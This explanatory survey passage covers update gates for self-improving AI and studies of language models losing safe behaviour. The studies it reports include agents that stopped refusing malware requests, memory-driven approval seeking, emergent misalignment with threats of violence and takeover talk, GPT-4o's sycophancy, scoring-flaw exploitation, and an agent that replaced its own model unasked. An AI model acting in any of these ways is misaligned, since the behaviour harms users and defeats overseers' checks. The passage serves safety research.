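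*Logical Induction* (2016) proves a form of self-trust for a program that assigns probabilities to logical statements and revises them over time. The program treats its future revisions as made only for good reasons. Even if it now gives a statement a low probability, it gives that statement at least 95 percent on the assumption that its future self will give it a probability above 95 percent.

*A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), a shorter account, explains that this trust avoids paradox because the program can refer to its future probabilities only approximately. An example is the sentence "my future self will give this sentence a probability below 0.5". If the future probability is exactly 0.5, the sentence is false, so the program should not adopt that probability. If the program knows only that the future probability will be extremely close to 0.5, it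 can consistently give the sentence a probability of about 0.5.

Logical induction shows that a program can trust its future beliefs without proving that they are all true. But the guarantees hold only in the long run, and a program's early beliefs can be almost anything. The guarantees also do not show that the program will approve its successor's actions.

*Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) addresses actions directly. It studies agents that follow updateless decision theory, meaning they choose the action they would have wanted to commit to before learning what situation they would face. The main theorem gives conditions under which such an agent never strictly prefers to modify itself. The agent needs to know the procedure that will choose its future actions, but not the actions themselves.

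The theorem depends on strong assumptions. The environment must not reward or punish an agent for how it thinks. Each self-modification can change only one future choice and cannot trigger another. The agent must also be able to estimate the value of its best future action before it knows which action that will be. Demski and colleagues compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you have found it.

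A further assumption rules out coordination problems. Suppose an agent chooses between a red and a green button, forgets its choice, and then chooses again. It gets $10 for choosing green twice, $5 for choosing red twice, and otherwise nothing. If it expects its other choice to be red, it will choose red both times and get $5, although choosing green both times would get it $10. Such an agent would have a good reason to modify itself.

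Demski and colleagues describe their results as mathematical sketches. They report that logical induction does not yet support a satisfactory version of updateless decision theory, so nobody has a tiling theorem for realistic agents with limited computing power. Even with such a theorem, an agent that does not want to change could keep a harmful goal as firmly as a good one.

### Statistical Gödel Machines

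Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026) write in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* that practical self-improving systems have replaced the Gödel machine's proofs with statistical estimates or benchmark tests. The Darwin Gödel Machine, for example, rewrites its own code but relies on external benchmarks to judge the results.

Wu and colleagues propose a stricter test in their Statistical Gödel Machine. An update must score better than the current version on new evaluation data, with high statistical confidence. All the tests share an error budget. If this budget is 5 percent and the assumptions hold, there is at least a 95 percent chance that every update accepted during the run is a real improvement.

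The process works as follows:

1. The system proposes changes and may screen them on development data.
2. It freezes one candidate, the current version, the scoring rule and the test.
3. It deducts the test's share of the error budget before seeing any results.
4. It compares the two versions on new data and adopts the candidate only if it passes.
5. It records the outcome and makes its next proposals from whichever version is now in use.

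The Statistical Gödel Machine only compares two versions on a chosen score, whereas Schmidhuber's machine must show that adopting an update is better than continuing to search. The Statistical Gödel Machine also has a protected layer that no update can change, which contains the evaluator, the test data, the test's code and the record of the budget. The system therefore avoids having to approve a new approval rule, but people still have to decide whether the protected layer is correct and whether its score measures what they care about.

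Wu and colleagues tested the method on a program that calculates integrals numerically. The program could choose among seven levels of detail, and its score was the share of 36 problems it solved to within 0.001. The researchers ran the test 2,000 times, with 40 proposals in each run.

| Rule for accepting updates | Runs that accepted a non-improving update | Final share of problems solved | Average comparisons per run |
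|---|---|---|---|
| Screening only | 76.5% | 75.8% | 320 |
| Screening, then a 5% test each time | 0% | 77.7% | 2,634 |
| Screening, then tests with a shared error budget | 0% | 77.7% | 2,848 |
| Reject every update | 0% | 47.2% | 0 |

The tests prevented the mistakes that screening made, but the error budget didn't help here, because repeated 5 percent tests did equally well with less data. With a stricter accuracy requirement of 0.0001, screening alone also made no mistakes and reached the same final score as the two testing methods. It used 320 comparisons per run, while they needed about 859 and 1,021.

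In four sets of simulated updates, the error budget reduced the share of runs that accepted a non-improving update from 3.35–3.95 percent with repeated 5 percent tests to 0.15–0.20 percent. However, at least 98.7 percent of this reduction came from runs whose only mistakes were accepting updates with no effect. The budget also led the system to reject more good updates, so it used more data and finished with a lower score in all four settings. The test had a 29 percent chance of approving an improvement of 0.1 at an allowed error of 5 percent, but less than a 5 percent chance at the error level allotted to the tenth attempt.

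Wu and colleagues then tried the method on an image classifier. They trained a ResNet-18 network for 90 passes through ImageNet-100, a set of photographs of 100 kinds of object. In each of two rounds, they made three copies of the current network and trained each for another 20 passes with a different learning rate, which sets how much the weights change at each step. They chose the copy that performed best on development data, then compared it with the current network on 25,000 random draws from a separate pool of about 50,000 images.

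| | First attempt | Second attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Gain on development data | 11.69 points | 0.43 points |
| Gain on confirmation data | 11.95 points | −0.02 points |
| Draws only the candidate got right | 3,941 | 401 |
| Draws only the current network got right | 954 | 405 |
| Allowed error | 2.5% | 0.83% |
| Decision | Adopt | Reject |

The second candidate came from the network adopted in the first round. On 12,804 images that the researchers had kept for a final check, the adopted network scored 77.35 percent, up from 65.36 percent at the start. The rejected candidate scored 77.39 percent, so rejecting it lost only 0.04 percentage points.

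This run shows that a system can adopt an update, continue learning from it and reject the next one. It provides little evidence about whether the error budget works over a long run, because there were only two attempts and the first gain was unusually large. An ordinary 5 percent test would have led to the same two decisions. The certificate for the adopted network covers only accuracy on the fixed pool of images.

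The 2026 revision of the paper no longer presents several earlier results as certified. For example, a reported gain of 5.51 points on another image dataset was measured against a different baseline, and the gain is 1.54 points in a matched comparison.

Wu and colleagues also identify a limit on how long this kind of learning can continue. If the new evidence for an update in any one test has a fixed maximum strength, and all the tests share a finite error budget, the expected number of accepted updates is finite. The system will eventually stop changing, even if improvements remain. It can avoid this by collecting stronger evidence as the tests become stricter.

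### When the set of possible models keeps growing

An agent may also change what kind of model it uses. *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (Wang, Dorchen and Jin, 2025) studies when such an agent can still learn reliably from limited data.

In one example, a model sorts numbers between −1 and 1 into two classes by the sign of a polynomial. The agent may add a higher power of x whenever this improves its results on the data it has. A polynomial of degree 19 can match any labels on 20 distinct points, even random ones, so a perfect fit no longer shows that the model has learned a real pattern. If the agent can keep raising the degree, it can always fit the data it has without being able to predict new cases.

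The VC dimension measures this flexibility as the largest number of points for which a family of models can produce every possible labelling. In this example, it is d + 1 for polynomials of degree d. Wang and colleagues prove that learning comes with a guarantee that holds for any distribution of data if and only if the set of all models an agent could reach through its own changes has a finite VC dimension.

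Limiting an agent's model family at each step does not necessarily limit the full set of rules it can reach. Suppose the family contains only one rule at any time, so its VC dimension is zero, but the agent can replace that rule with any other. The set of rules it can reach then contains every possible rule and has infinite VC dimension.

Wang and colleagues propose a "Two-Gate" rule, which accepts an update only if it meets two conditions:

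- The new model belongs to a family chosen in advance, with a VC dimension of at most K.
- Its error on validation data is lower than the old model's by at least 2ε + τ.

ε is the largest likely difference between validation error and true error for any model in the family, and τ is the minimum true improvement. In the worst case, the old model's true error is ε lower than its validation error and the new model's is ε higher, so a drop of 2ε + τ in validation error leaves a true improvement of τ.

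The margin ε is proportional to √((K + ln(1/β))/n), where n is the number of validation cases and β is the allowed chance that the margin fails. With the constant set to 1 for illustration, 10,000 cases and a β of 5 percent give a margin of 3.6 percentage points for K = 10 and 31.7 points for K = 1,000. An update then needs a measured gain of more than 7 points in the family with K = 10 and more than 63 points in the family with K = 1,000. A very flexible family could therefore make almost any update impossible to approve.

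In return, the agent can use the same validation data for any number of updates, because the margin covers every model in the family. The number of accepted updates is also limited. If the true error starts at 30 percent, the best model in the family has an error of 10 percent, and each update must lower the error by at least 1 percentage point, the agent can accept at most 20 updates.

This theorem does not invalidate the ImageNet-100 test, which judged each frozen candidate on a separate pool of images. The theorem also concerns guarantees that hold for every possible data distribution. Large neural networks often predict well in practice even though they are too flexible for such bounds to be useful.

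The Two-Gate rule works only if the agent cannot weaken it. Wang and colleagues suggest making the gate unchangeable, enforcing it from outside the agent, or allowing only changes to it that preserve the limit on VC dimension. They do not claim to solve the problem of verifying the checker itself.

### Why no gate can judge every program

Suppose a gate compares any two programs and always reaches a decision. It is sound if it accepts only improvements, and complete if it accepts all of them. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) proves that no such computable gate can be both, even if it is perfectly protected, when programs can run for an unlimited time and refer to the gate.

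Their proof uses a very simple score. A program scores 1 if it eventually outputs 1 when given the input 0, and otherwise scores 0. The current program, p, outputs 0, so its score is 0. The proposed replacement, q, does the following:

1. It runs the gate to find out whether the gate would accept q as a replacement for p.
2. If the gate would accept q, it outputs 0.
3. If the gate would reject q, it outputs 1.

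If the gate accepts q, then q scores 0, so the gate has approved a program that is no better than p. If the gate rejects q, then q scores 1, so the gate has blocked a real improvement. Kleene's recursion theorem guarantees that a program can refer to its own code, as q does.

The same argument applies to other scores that depend only on what a program does, as long as some programs score higher than others. For example, if safe programs score 1 and unsafe programs score 0, no gate can approve every safe replacement for an unsafe program without also approving at least one unsafe replacement.

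Moser and colleagues also consider two ways to avoid the result, but neither works. The first is a gate that searches a list of proposals and returns one improvement. It fails because the list could contain q and copies of p, with q written to output 0 if the gate selects it and 1 otherwise. The second is a gate that makes random choices, which cannot keep its error rate at or below one third on every pair of programs. If it could, a program could compute the gate's exact probability of accepting each update and choose the more likely decision, which would produce the perfect gate that the theorem rules out.

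Keeping the gate's code secret makes it harder for an agent to write q, but q still exists, and the agent may learn to predict the gate's decisions from past ones. The theorem does not cover a gate that consults a person, but the person can still be wrong.

The theorem allows gates with only one of the two guarantees. A gate that rejects everything is sound, and one that accepts everything is complete. A Gödel machine is more useful because it accepts any improvement it can prove. Its approvals are sound if its axioms are true. But Moser and colleagues show that such a gate must miss infinitely many real improvements under their score. To prove that a new program is better, the gate may have to prove that the old one will never output 1, and no fixed set of axioms can settle every such case.

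Limiting the time and the number of proposals restores both guarantees. Suppose a program scores 1 only if it outputs 1 within T steps, and the gate examines at most B proposals and can generate each one within a separate fixed time. The gate can then run every proposed program for up to T steps and return the first one that scores higher than the current version. The program q no longer causes a contradiction, because it would have to run the gate to compute the gate's decision. That takes more than T steps, so q runs out of time and scores 0.

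Similarly, the complete verifiers for collision-avoidance networks are possible because a network of fixed size always finishes after a known number of operations, unlike an agent that can run arbitrary code.

The restored guarantee covers only the time-limited score, which can rise while the true score falls. Suppose a program answers ten questions correctly but exceeds the time limit on each, so its time-limited score is 0 and its true score is 10. An update makes one answer fast enough to count but makes another wrong. The time-limited score rises to 1, so the gate accepts the update, although the true score has fallen to 9. After four more updates of the same kind, both scores are 5.

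The decline in this example occurs without any attempt to deceive the gate. Hamm and Zhang compare each version with the original to prevent small losses from accumulating, but that comparison would not reveal the decline either, because the timed score keeps improving. Moser and colleagues recommend occasional tests with a longer time limit, which would show that the original program got more answers right. They leave open how much performance could be lost if an agent adapts to the test schedule.

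## Language models that lose safe behaviour as they learn

An update gate protects only the properties it measures, and gates for language models usually measure how well a model does its tasks. Developers also train chat models to refuse harmful requests, such as writing malware, and a better score in coding or mathematics does not show whether the model still refuses them.

In 2023, Xiangyu Qi and colleagues found that fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusals even when the new data are harmless. Fine-tuning is extra training of a finished model on a smaller dataset. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado report the same result for Mistral-7B models in *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning* (2026). In such studies, people choose the training data and can inspect it. In *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025), Shao, Ren and colleagues instead studied agents that direct their own learning. They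 call it "misevolution" when this learning has unintended and harmful results.

### Four parts that can change

Shao and colleagues divide an agent into four parts:

- The model is the language model itself, which changes when training adjusts its weights.
- The memory holds notes on past tasks, which the agent retrieves and adds to its prompt.
- The tools are programs that the agent writes or downloads and can call again later.
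- The workflow sets out which steps the agent takes and how they fit together.

After each task, an update rule f turns the current parts θ into new ones:

θ′ = f(θ, τ, r)

Here τ is the record of what the agent did and r is the feedback it received. Designers usually choose the rule f to improve performance over many tasks, so it doesn't favour preserving refusals unless they design it to.

### Self-training

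Absolute Zero is a training method in which a model invents coding problems, tries to solve them, and learns from the results of running its code. Shao and colleagues compared four published models trained this way with the Qwen2.5 models they started from. The table gives the percentage of safe responses to three sets of harmful requests, before and after self-training. For RedCode-Gen, a set of 160 requests for malware, it gives the percentage of requests the model refused.

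| Starting model | HarmBench | HEx-PHI | SALAD-Bench | RedCode-Gen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base, 7 billion parameters | 64.0 → 59.5 | 59.0 → 56.3 | 75.4 → 69.2 | not tested |
| Base, 14 billion | 64.8 → 57.0 | 70.3 → 58.7 | 78.2 → 70.8 | not tested |
| Coder, 7 billion | 70.5 → 63.5 | 70.0 → 59.3 | 82.1 → 72.7 | 31.3 → 0.6 |
| Coder, 14 billion | 66.5 → 60.8 | 55.3 → 45.0 | 73.4 → 67.7 | 32.5 → 5.0 |

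Every safety score fell after self-training. The smaller coding model went from refusing 50 of the malware requests to refusing only one. Its accuracy on a set of mathematics problems rose from 54.0 to 72.6 percent, so the update would have passed a gate that measured only task performance.

To track the decline, the researchers ran the training themselves on the two smaller models for 200 steps and repeated the HarmBench test every 10 steps. Safety declined gradually in both models. The curves they drew through the measurements are smoothed, so they show a downward trend but not that every step made the models less safe.

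The researchers found nothing harmful in the smaller coding model's generated problems and solutions. They then fine-tuned the original model to imitate the correct solutions. The share of safe responses on HarmBench fell to 52.25 percent, compared with 63.5 percent after self-training. The researchers suggest that optimising for a task may do more damage than the content of the data.

Two other agents, AgentGen and SEAgent, also became less safe. AgentGen started from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. SEAgent operates a computer and sets itself tasks of increasing difficulty. In a test with 140 cases, the share in which SEAgent completed something unsafe rose from 39.5 to 55.3 percent. The share rose from 18.2 to 71.4 percent for phishing websites and fell from 44.4 to 12.5 percent for cases involving CAPTCHAs, but each category contained only a few cases.

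These experiments do not show what self-training would do to the strongest commercial models. All the models had open weights, and two of the four in the table started from base models, which normally have no safety training. Those two already gave unsafe answers to more than a third of the HarmBench requests, so they had less safety to lose than a typical chat model.

### Memory without any change in weights

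An agent can also come to refuse fewer harmful requests while its weights stay fixed. Shao and colleagues gave SE-Agent, a coding agent built on a 480-billion-parameter Qwen model, three rounds of practice on 50 ordinary software problems. The agent summarised what had worked, and the researchers added these notes to its prompt when they tested it on 160 malware requests from RedCode-Gen. Its refusal rate fell from 99.4 to 54.4 percent, and the rate of harmful completions rose from 0.6 to 20.6 percent. The remaining 25 percent of answers counted as neither.

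The comparison is flawed because the prompts differed. The prompt before practice described the model only as a helpful coding assistant. The later prompt added an instruction to use its strategies and memories to complete the current task, and some of the drop may come from that instruction rather than from the notes.

*On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar effect in seven models using two other memory systems. The agents collected notes only from harmless tasks, but all seven then carried out harmful tasks more often on each of three benchmarks. To check whether longer prompts were responsible, the researchers replaced the notes with extra system instructions of the same length. The table shows the percentage of harmful web tasks that succeeded.

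| Model | No memory | With memory | Extra instructions instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37 | 51 | 38 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17 | 22 | 17 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48 | 64 | 49 |
| Qwen3-235B | 39 | 51 | 41 |
| Qwen3-8B | 65 | 79 | 68 |

The extra length had little effect, so the notes themselves caused most of the increase. Zhao and colleagues read cases in which the notes had turned a safe response into an unsafe one. Most of the notes described how to complete a task but not when to stop. Retrieving more notes at once made the agents less safe, and they did not recover in runs of more than 800 steps. These models all date from 2025 or earlier, and the results may differ for newer ones.

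An agent can also learn from its memories to seek good ratings. Shao and colleagues wrote 40 cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance. Each included three past successes and three failures, chosen so that the action with the best record was wrong for the new request. In one case, reassurance had earned higher ratings than advice to go to hospital. When a user reported a gunshot wound, Gemini 2.5 Pro suggested deep breathing, while Claude Sonnet 4 told the user to call an ambulance. In one run, Gemini 2.5 Pro acted badly in 39 of the 40 cases and GPT-5 in 14. Without the memories, none of the seven models tested acted badly in any case.

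Because the researchers wrote the memories to mislead, these rates measure how easily a model can be misled, not how often it would happen in use. In a separate simulation, a customer-service agent built its own memory over 100 conversations. It behaved well until about the 60th, then began to give refunds too freely. Shortly before this change, it had granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating. The published instructions for the simulated customer instead describe a shopper who gives high ratings only to a salesperson who lies about a drone, so it is unclear what ratings the refund agent was learning from.

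### Tools and workflows

Shao and colleagues tested tool reuse with 25 pairs of tasks. An agent could write a tool for a harmless task, such as unpacking an archive, and then reuse it on a similar task with a security risk, such as unpacking an archive built to overwrite system files. On average, the agents handled the riskier task unsafely in 65.5 percent of cases. The figure of over 76 percent in the paper's introduction is for GPT-4o alone. The experiment did not include agents that wrote new code for every task, so it does not show how much of the risk came from reuse.

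The agents also usually failed to notice malicious code in external software. The researchers made 371 samples by hiding such code in copies of popular open-source projects, then asked six models to turn the samples into tools. No model refused more than 7.28 percent of them.

In the workflow experiment, a program searched for 20 rounds for a better way to organise a coding agent. It selected a workflow in which the agent generates three answers and chooses among them, which raised accuracy on ordinary coding problems from 81.6 to 93.3 percent. But the refusal rate on malware requests fell from 36.3 to 5.6 percent, and the rate of harmful completions rose from 54.4 to 83.1 percent.

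The step that chose among the three answers tended to pick the most detailed one, which was often the most harmful. If each answer has a 36.3 percent chance of being a refusal and the agent picks a refusal only when all three are refusals, it would refuse 0.363³ = 4.8 percent of requests. That is close to the measured 5.6 percent, although three answers from one model are not independent. The new workflow contained no harmful instruction, and the model's weights had not changed.

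### The limits of AI judges

AI models judged most of these responses. For the misleading memories, Shao and colleagues compared the judge with human experts and found at most two disagreements in 40 cases for any model. Agreement was also good for the reused tools. For the self-training results and the malware requests, they used each benchmark's own judge or judging instructions and report no comparison with human experts. The scoring rule also affects the result. On HEx-PHI, a judge scores harm from 1 to 5, and every answer below 5 counted as safe, including answers that broke the rules less severely.

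Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, show that a safety judge can give misleading results after fine-tuning. They trained a model on multiple-choice questions until it answered almost everything, including requests for dangerous information, with a single letter. Llama Guard, a widely used safety judge, marked many of these letters as unsafe, so the model appeared to have become less safe when it had actually lost the ability to hold a conversation. The researchers also found that conclusions about the same models could change with the choice of benchmark or judge.

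### Why harmless training weakens refusals

In *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned eight chat models on five harmless datasets, producing 138 versions. In 84 of them, the share of harmful requests that the model carried out rose by at least 10 percentage points. Datasets of general instructions caused most of the increase. After brief training on Alpaca, a set of everyday instructions with helpful answers, a Llama model that had refused to explain how to rob a bank began to list the steps. It still refused when given the same amount of training on school mathematics problems instead.

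Weaker refusals could mean that the model no longer distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones, or that it still does but answers the harmful ones anyway. To find out, Cao and colleagues trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a network's internal activations, to separate harmful requests from harmless ones in each original model. They then applied each probe, unchanged, to the fine-tuned versions of that model.

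At the end of the user's request, the probe worked as well as before in all 138 models, including one that carried out 92 percent of harmful requests. But slightly later, at the last position before the answer begins, the gap between harmful and harmless requests shrank to a median of 38 percent of its original size in models with weakened refusals, compared with 87 percent in the others. The gap was smaller in models whose compliance had risen more.

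This pattern suggests that the models retained information about which requests were harmful, but that it had less influence on how they began their answers. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) proposes a similar explanation, in which harmless fine-tuning disrupts the output-side pathway that produces refusals. The evidence for it is still indirect because, as Cao and colleagues caution, a probe can show that a model contains information but not whether the model uses it.

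Repeated runs on the same data gave harmful-compliance rates up to 26 points apart. Shao and colleagues had only one published model of each type and size, so chance could explain some of the smaller declines in their table of self-training results. It is less likely to explain why all four models became less safe on every benchmark.

Vishnubhotla and colleagues found a less worrying pattern in four smaller models. Safety usually fell during the first one or two passes through the data and then improved. Two 8-billion-parameter models ended about as safe as they had started, and only the smallest model ended less safe on average. Cao and colleagues trained most of their models on only 1,600 examples, so they may have measured a similar early drop before any recovery. An agent that keeps learning in deployment would still be in use while it was less safe.

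### Emergent misalignment

Fine-tuning can also make a model express harmful views that nobody asked for. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on code with security flaws. The model then answered unrelated questions by expressing a wish to harm people or take over the world. The researchers called this emergent misalignment.

Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, repeated the experiment on GPT-4o and 12 open models. They trained one copy of each model on insecure code and another on secure code to isolate the effect of the flaws. Each copy then completed 240 neutral sentence openings, including one about what it would do if someone betrayed its trust. The copy of the largest model trained on secure code wrote that it would end the friendship, while the copy trained on insecure code wrote that it would find the person and threaten them with a gun.

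The effect appeared in GPT-4o, but only two of the 12 open models showed it in both training runs, and each of those two had more than 200 billion parameters. The original study also reported the effect mainly on eight questions that the researchers picked afterwards because the answers were interesting. On those questions, 20 percent of answers were misaligned, compared with 6 percent on 48 questions chosen in advance.

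Researchers disagree about the cause of emergent misalignment. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) argues that narrow training activates a kind of character the model already contains. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) found that three of the five components most involved in the behaviour were the same in every fine-tuned version, which is consistent with a shared mechanism. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) urges caution because the effect was very sensitive to superficial features of the training data, such as the length of the answers. According to *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), the competing explanations rest on different models and datasets, so nobody can yet test them against each other.

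An agent that trains itself could lose safe behaviour even without training on harmful material. Schreiber and Goldstein cite an experiment in which models became misaligned after learning to exploit flaws in a scoring system. A self-training agent could discover such flaws on its own.

### Stopping earlier and retraining for safety

Schreiber and Goldstein recommend stopping training early. In the seven runs where misalignment appeared, the models had learned an average of 93 percent of the task before it became detectable. The largest model had learned at least 93 percent of the task by step 8 of 40 and was still safe, in the sense that the test found no statistically significant difference between it and the copy trained on secure code. But when the researchers used prompts designed to provoke bad behaviour, one model whose training had been stopped early did about as badly as the fully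 trained version.

In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026), Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues tried different learning schedules on one narrow task. They found none that gave much better behaviour for the same training loss, which measures how well a model fits its data. Stopping training early may therefore limit the damage mainly because the model learns less of the task.

Developers can also add safety training after each update. Shao and colleagues did this for the smaller base model, using 1,000 examples that each paired a safer answer with a less safe one. The model's HarmBench score rose from 59.5 to 62.75 percent, still below the original 64.0.

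Ruellan and Benavides-Prado taught two models three tasks in succession: writing code, summarising German news and answering science questions. Without safety examples, both models answered more harmful requests after training than before, and the last task strongly affected how many. The researchers then added 500 safety examples to every 5,000 task examples and compared two ways of learning from them.

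| Method, tested on Mistral-7B | Change in harmful responses | Change in refusals of harmless requests |
|---|---|---|
| Learn the safe answers supplied | −51.1 points | +53.4 points |
| Match the original model's outputs | −5.4 points | +5.1 points |

Learning the supplied answers made the model far safer, but also made it refuse many harmless requests that sounded dangerous. Matching the original model avoided most of these refusals, though it can preserve the original model's mistakes. Combining the two methods gave results in between. Scores on the three tasks hardly changed, so a developer who looked only at those scores would have missed the extra refusals.

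The same trade-off occurs in memory. When Zhao and colleagues let agents store examples of their own refusals, the agents carried out fewer harmful tasks but also completed fewer harmless ones.

### Limits on which weights may move

Some methods try to prevent the loss by restricting how fine-tuning can change a model. SafeLoRA treats the difference between a model's weights before and after its original safety training as the safe direction. If an update departs too far from that direction, SafeLoRA projects it back. The method assumes that keeping the weights close to the safe direction also preserves refusals, but unlike a certified region, it provides no proof of how the model will behave.

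*RefusalGuard* (2026) reports that protecting the internal structure associated with refusals preserves refusals far better than other methods do. However, Ruellan and Benavides-Prado found that this kind of structure can predict behaviour poorly. The training that made their models safest also moved the internal refusal signal further from its original direction. In the Llama model, refusals largely persisted even when the researchers removed the signal entirely.

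*SafeAnchor* (2026) is designed for models that learn one subject after another. It aims to keep the safety score S of every version close to that of the original:

S(θₜ) ≥ (1 − ε) × S(θ₀)

If the original model scores 90 and ε is 0.05, no later version should score below 85.5. Comparing each version with the original stops small losses from adding up, as in Hamm and Zhang's method, but the condition covers only what the safety score measures.

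It is hard to say which of these methods works best. Vishnubhotla and colleagues compared the published tests of SafeLoRA and a similar method and found that the tests differed in their training settings, harmful questions and judges.

### Checks on new memories and tools

The simplest remedy for unsafe memories is a warning. Shao and colleagues told their coding agent that its memories were for reference only and that it had to decide for itself. Harmful completions fell from 20.6 to 13.1 percent, and the agent solved as many software problems as before. Refusals rose from 54.4 to 66.9 percent, still far below the original rate of 99.4 percent.

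A warning worked better for outside software than in the workflow experiment. When the researchers told the models to refuse unsafe projects, the most cautious model refused 69.0 percent of the malicious samples, up from 7.28 percent. The test did not measure how many safe projects the models would also reject after the warning. In the workflow experiment, a similar warning reduced harmful completions only from 83.1 to 77.5 percent.

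DoppelVet, the gate that compares a proposed update with an alternative that scores the same, gave stronger results. Duan and colleagues tested it in simulated grid worlds where agents updated themselves ten times in a row. Behaviour got worse at some point in 30.39 percent of runs without the gate and 0.43 percent of runs with it, and no run with the gate ended worse than it began. If the gate cannot find a suitable alternative, it leaves the agent unchanged. It also saves the previous state so the agent can return to it if a problem appears later. The method requires replaying a situation exactly, which is easy in a grid world but hard when an agent deals with real customers.

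Checking an update only when it is made may not be enough. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026), a survey, argues that developers should check an update again whenever the agent reuses it. One of Shao and colleagues' agents wrote a tool that removed names and phone numbers from customer records, which was all the first task required. The agent later used the same tool, unchanged, on medical records, and the tool left in ages and postal codes, which can identify a patient.

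### Guarantees that hold for any weights

None of the remedies so far proves that a model will behave safely after it learns. Banerjee, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *SEVerA*, obtain a proof by putting a runtime guard around every call to a language model. The user first states a condition Φ on the inputs and a condition Ψ on the outputs. The finished agent f must satisfy

Φ(x) → Ψ(x, f(x)) for every input x

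For an airline's customer-service agent, Ψ might require the agent to confirm a customer's identity before opening a booking. The system then works as follows:

1. A language model writes a program that calls other language models, and gives each call a contract that its output must meet.
2. A verifier proves that the whole program satisfies Ψ as long as every call meets its contract.
3. When the program runs, a trusted checker tests each output and rejects any that break the contract.
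4. If the model produces no acceptable output, the program uses a fallback that the verifier has already approved.

As with Simplex, the models can then keep learning without a new proof. Banerjee and colleagues found no violations in their four kinds of task. They cite earlier results in which unconstrained agents broke company policies in 68 to 76 percent of interactions. Their airline agent completed 52.6 percent of its tasks, so it followed the rules even when it failed to help the customer.

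The guarantee covers only properties that a program can check, such as the order of tool calls or the format of an answer. A contract against harmful advice would need an AI judge, and the proof would be only as reliable as that judge.

Sengupta (2026), in *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates*, offers a statistical guarantee. The main model stays frozen, and the agent can change only a small add-on and the software around it. Each change must pass a test, and all the tests share one error budget. On 52 software problems, the system solved four more with one strong model and five more with another than it did with its added mechanisms switched off. These results concern coding ability. The memory experiments show that freezing the weights does not protect refusals, so developers would need to test refusals separately at every update.

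The first safety test is not enough on its own. *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* (2026) proves that if later updates are unrestricted, evidence that the first update succeeded guarantees nothing about the results of later ones. The theorem concerns task performance, but the examples in this section give no reason to expect safety to be easier to predict.

A gate also works only if every change has to pass through it. *Agentic Self-Modification in Open-Weights Systems* (September 2026) describes an experiment by the security company Irregular in which a coding agent retrained and replaced its own model without being asked.

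## The GPT-4o update that passed its tests

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the language model that then powered ChatGPT, which about 500 million people were using each week. The update had gone through the company's usual review, but OpenAI withdrew it within days because it made the chatbot flatter its users.

OpenAI released two accounts of what happened. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published on 29 April, the company says it gave too much weight to short-term feedback. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published three days later, describes the training and the review in more detail.

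### What changed in training

OpenAI retrained GPT-4o between releases rather than having it learn continuously, and had made five major updates to its personality and helpfulness since May 2024. For each update, engineers try many small changes separately, combine them into one model and then evaluate that model.

The last stage of training is reinforcement learning. The model writes responses to a prompt, and training makes responses like the higher-rated ones more likely. The ratings come from several reward signals, which cover things such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answer.

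The April update changed how the model used feedback, memory and recent data. It also added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping flattery in check.

A small example shows how this can happen. Suppose the main signal gives a frank answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while user feedback gives them 0.5 and 0.9. If feedback has weight w and the main signal has weight 1 − w, the totals are:

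frank answer: 0.8 − 0.3w

flattering answer: 0.6 + 0.3w

Training favours the frank answer as long as w is below 1/3. A change that raises w from 0 to 0.2 looks harmless, and so does a second change of the same size tested separately. Together they raise w to 0.4, and training then favours the flattering answer.

### What the review found

OpenAI checked the update in four ways:

| Check | What it covered | Result |
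|---|---|---|
| Automated tests | Mathematics, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness | Generally good |
| Safety tests | Mainly help for malicious users, and answers on subjects such as suicide and health | Did not block the release |
| Trial with a small number of users | Ratings, preferences between answers and patterns of use | Users seemed to like it |
| Conversations with expert testers | How the model behaves in practice | Some testers felt it was slightly off |

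Nobody had told the testers to look for sycophancy, the habit of telling people what they want to hear, although staff had been discussing that risk for some time. Some testers were more concerned about a change in tone and style. OpenAI had to choose between good test results and a few people's impressions, and it released the update, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

The user trial was weaker evidence than it seemed because it counted thumbs-up ratings, which training had rewarded the model for earning. A model that has learned to win approval should do well in such a trial whether or not its advice is good. A larger trial would have measured approval more precisely but would not have fixed this problem. A statistical gate like the one for the insulin controller would probably also have let the update through if it had scored user approval.

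### Four days in use

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. OpenAI watched the early reactions over the next two days, and by Sunday it was clear that something was wrong. The model validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, a news article, repeats an example from Bloomberg in which a user pretending to have an eating disorder asked for affirmations that celebrated hunger and dizziness, and ChatGPT supplied them.

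Late on Sunday, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with every conversation. This quickly reduced much of the harm. On Monday the company began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours. It could do this because it had kept the old version, but restoring it could not help people who had already acted on bad advice.

OpenAI had at least partly foreseen the problem. Its Model Spec, a document that sets out how its models should behave, already discouraged sycophancy, and its researchers were studying emotional reliance on chatbots. But none of this work had become a test that an update had to pass. OpenAI tested for hallucination (stating false things as fact) and deception mostly to track progress, so a bad result would not directly have stopped a release.

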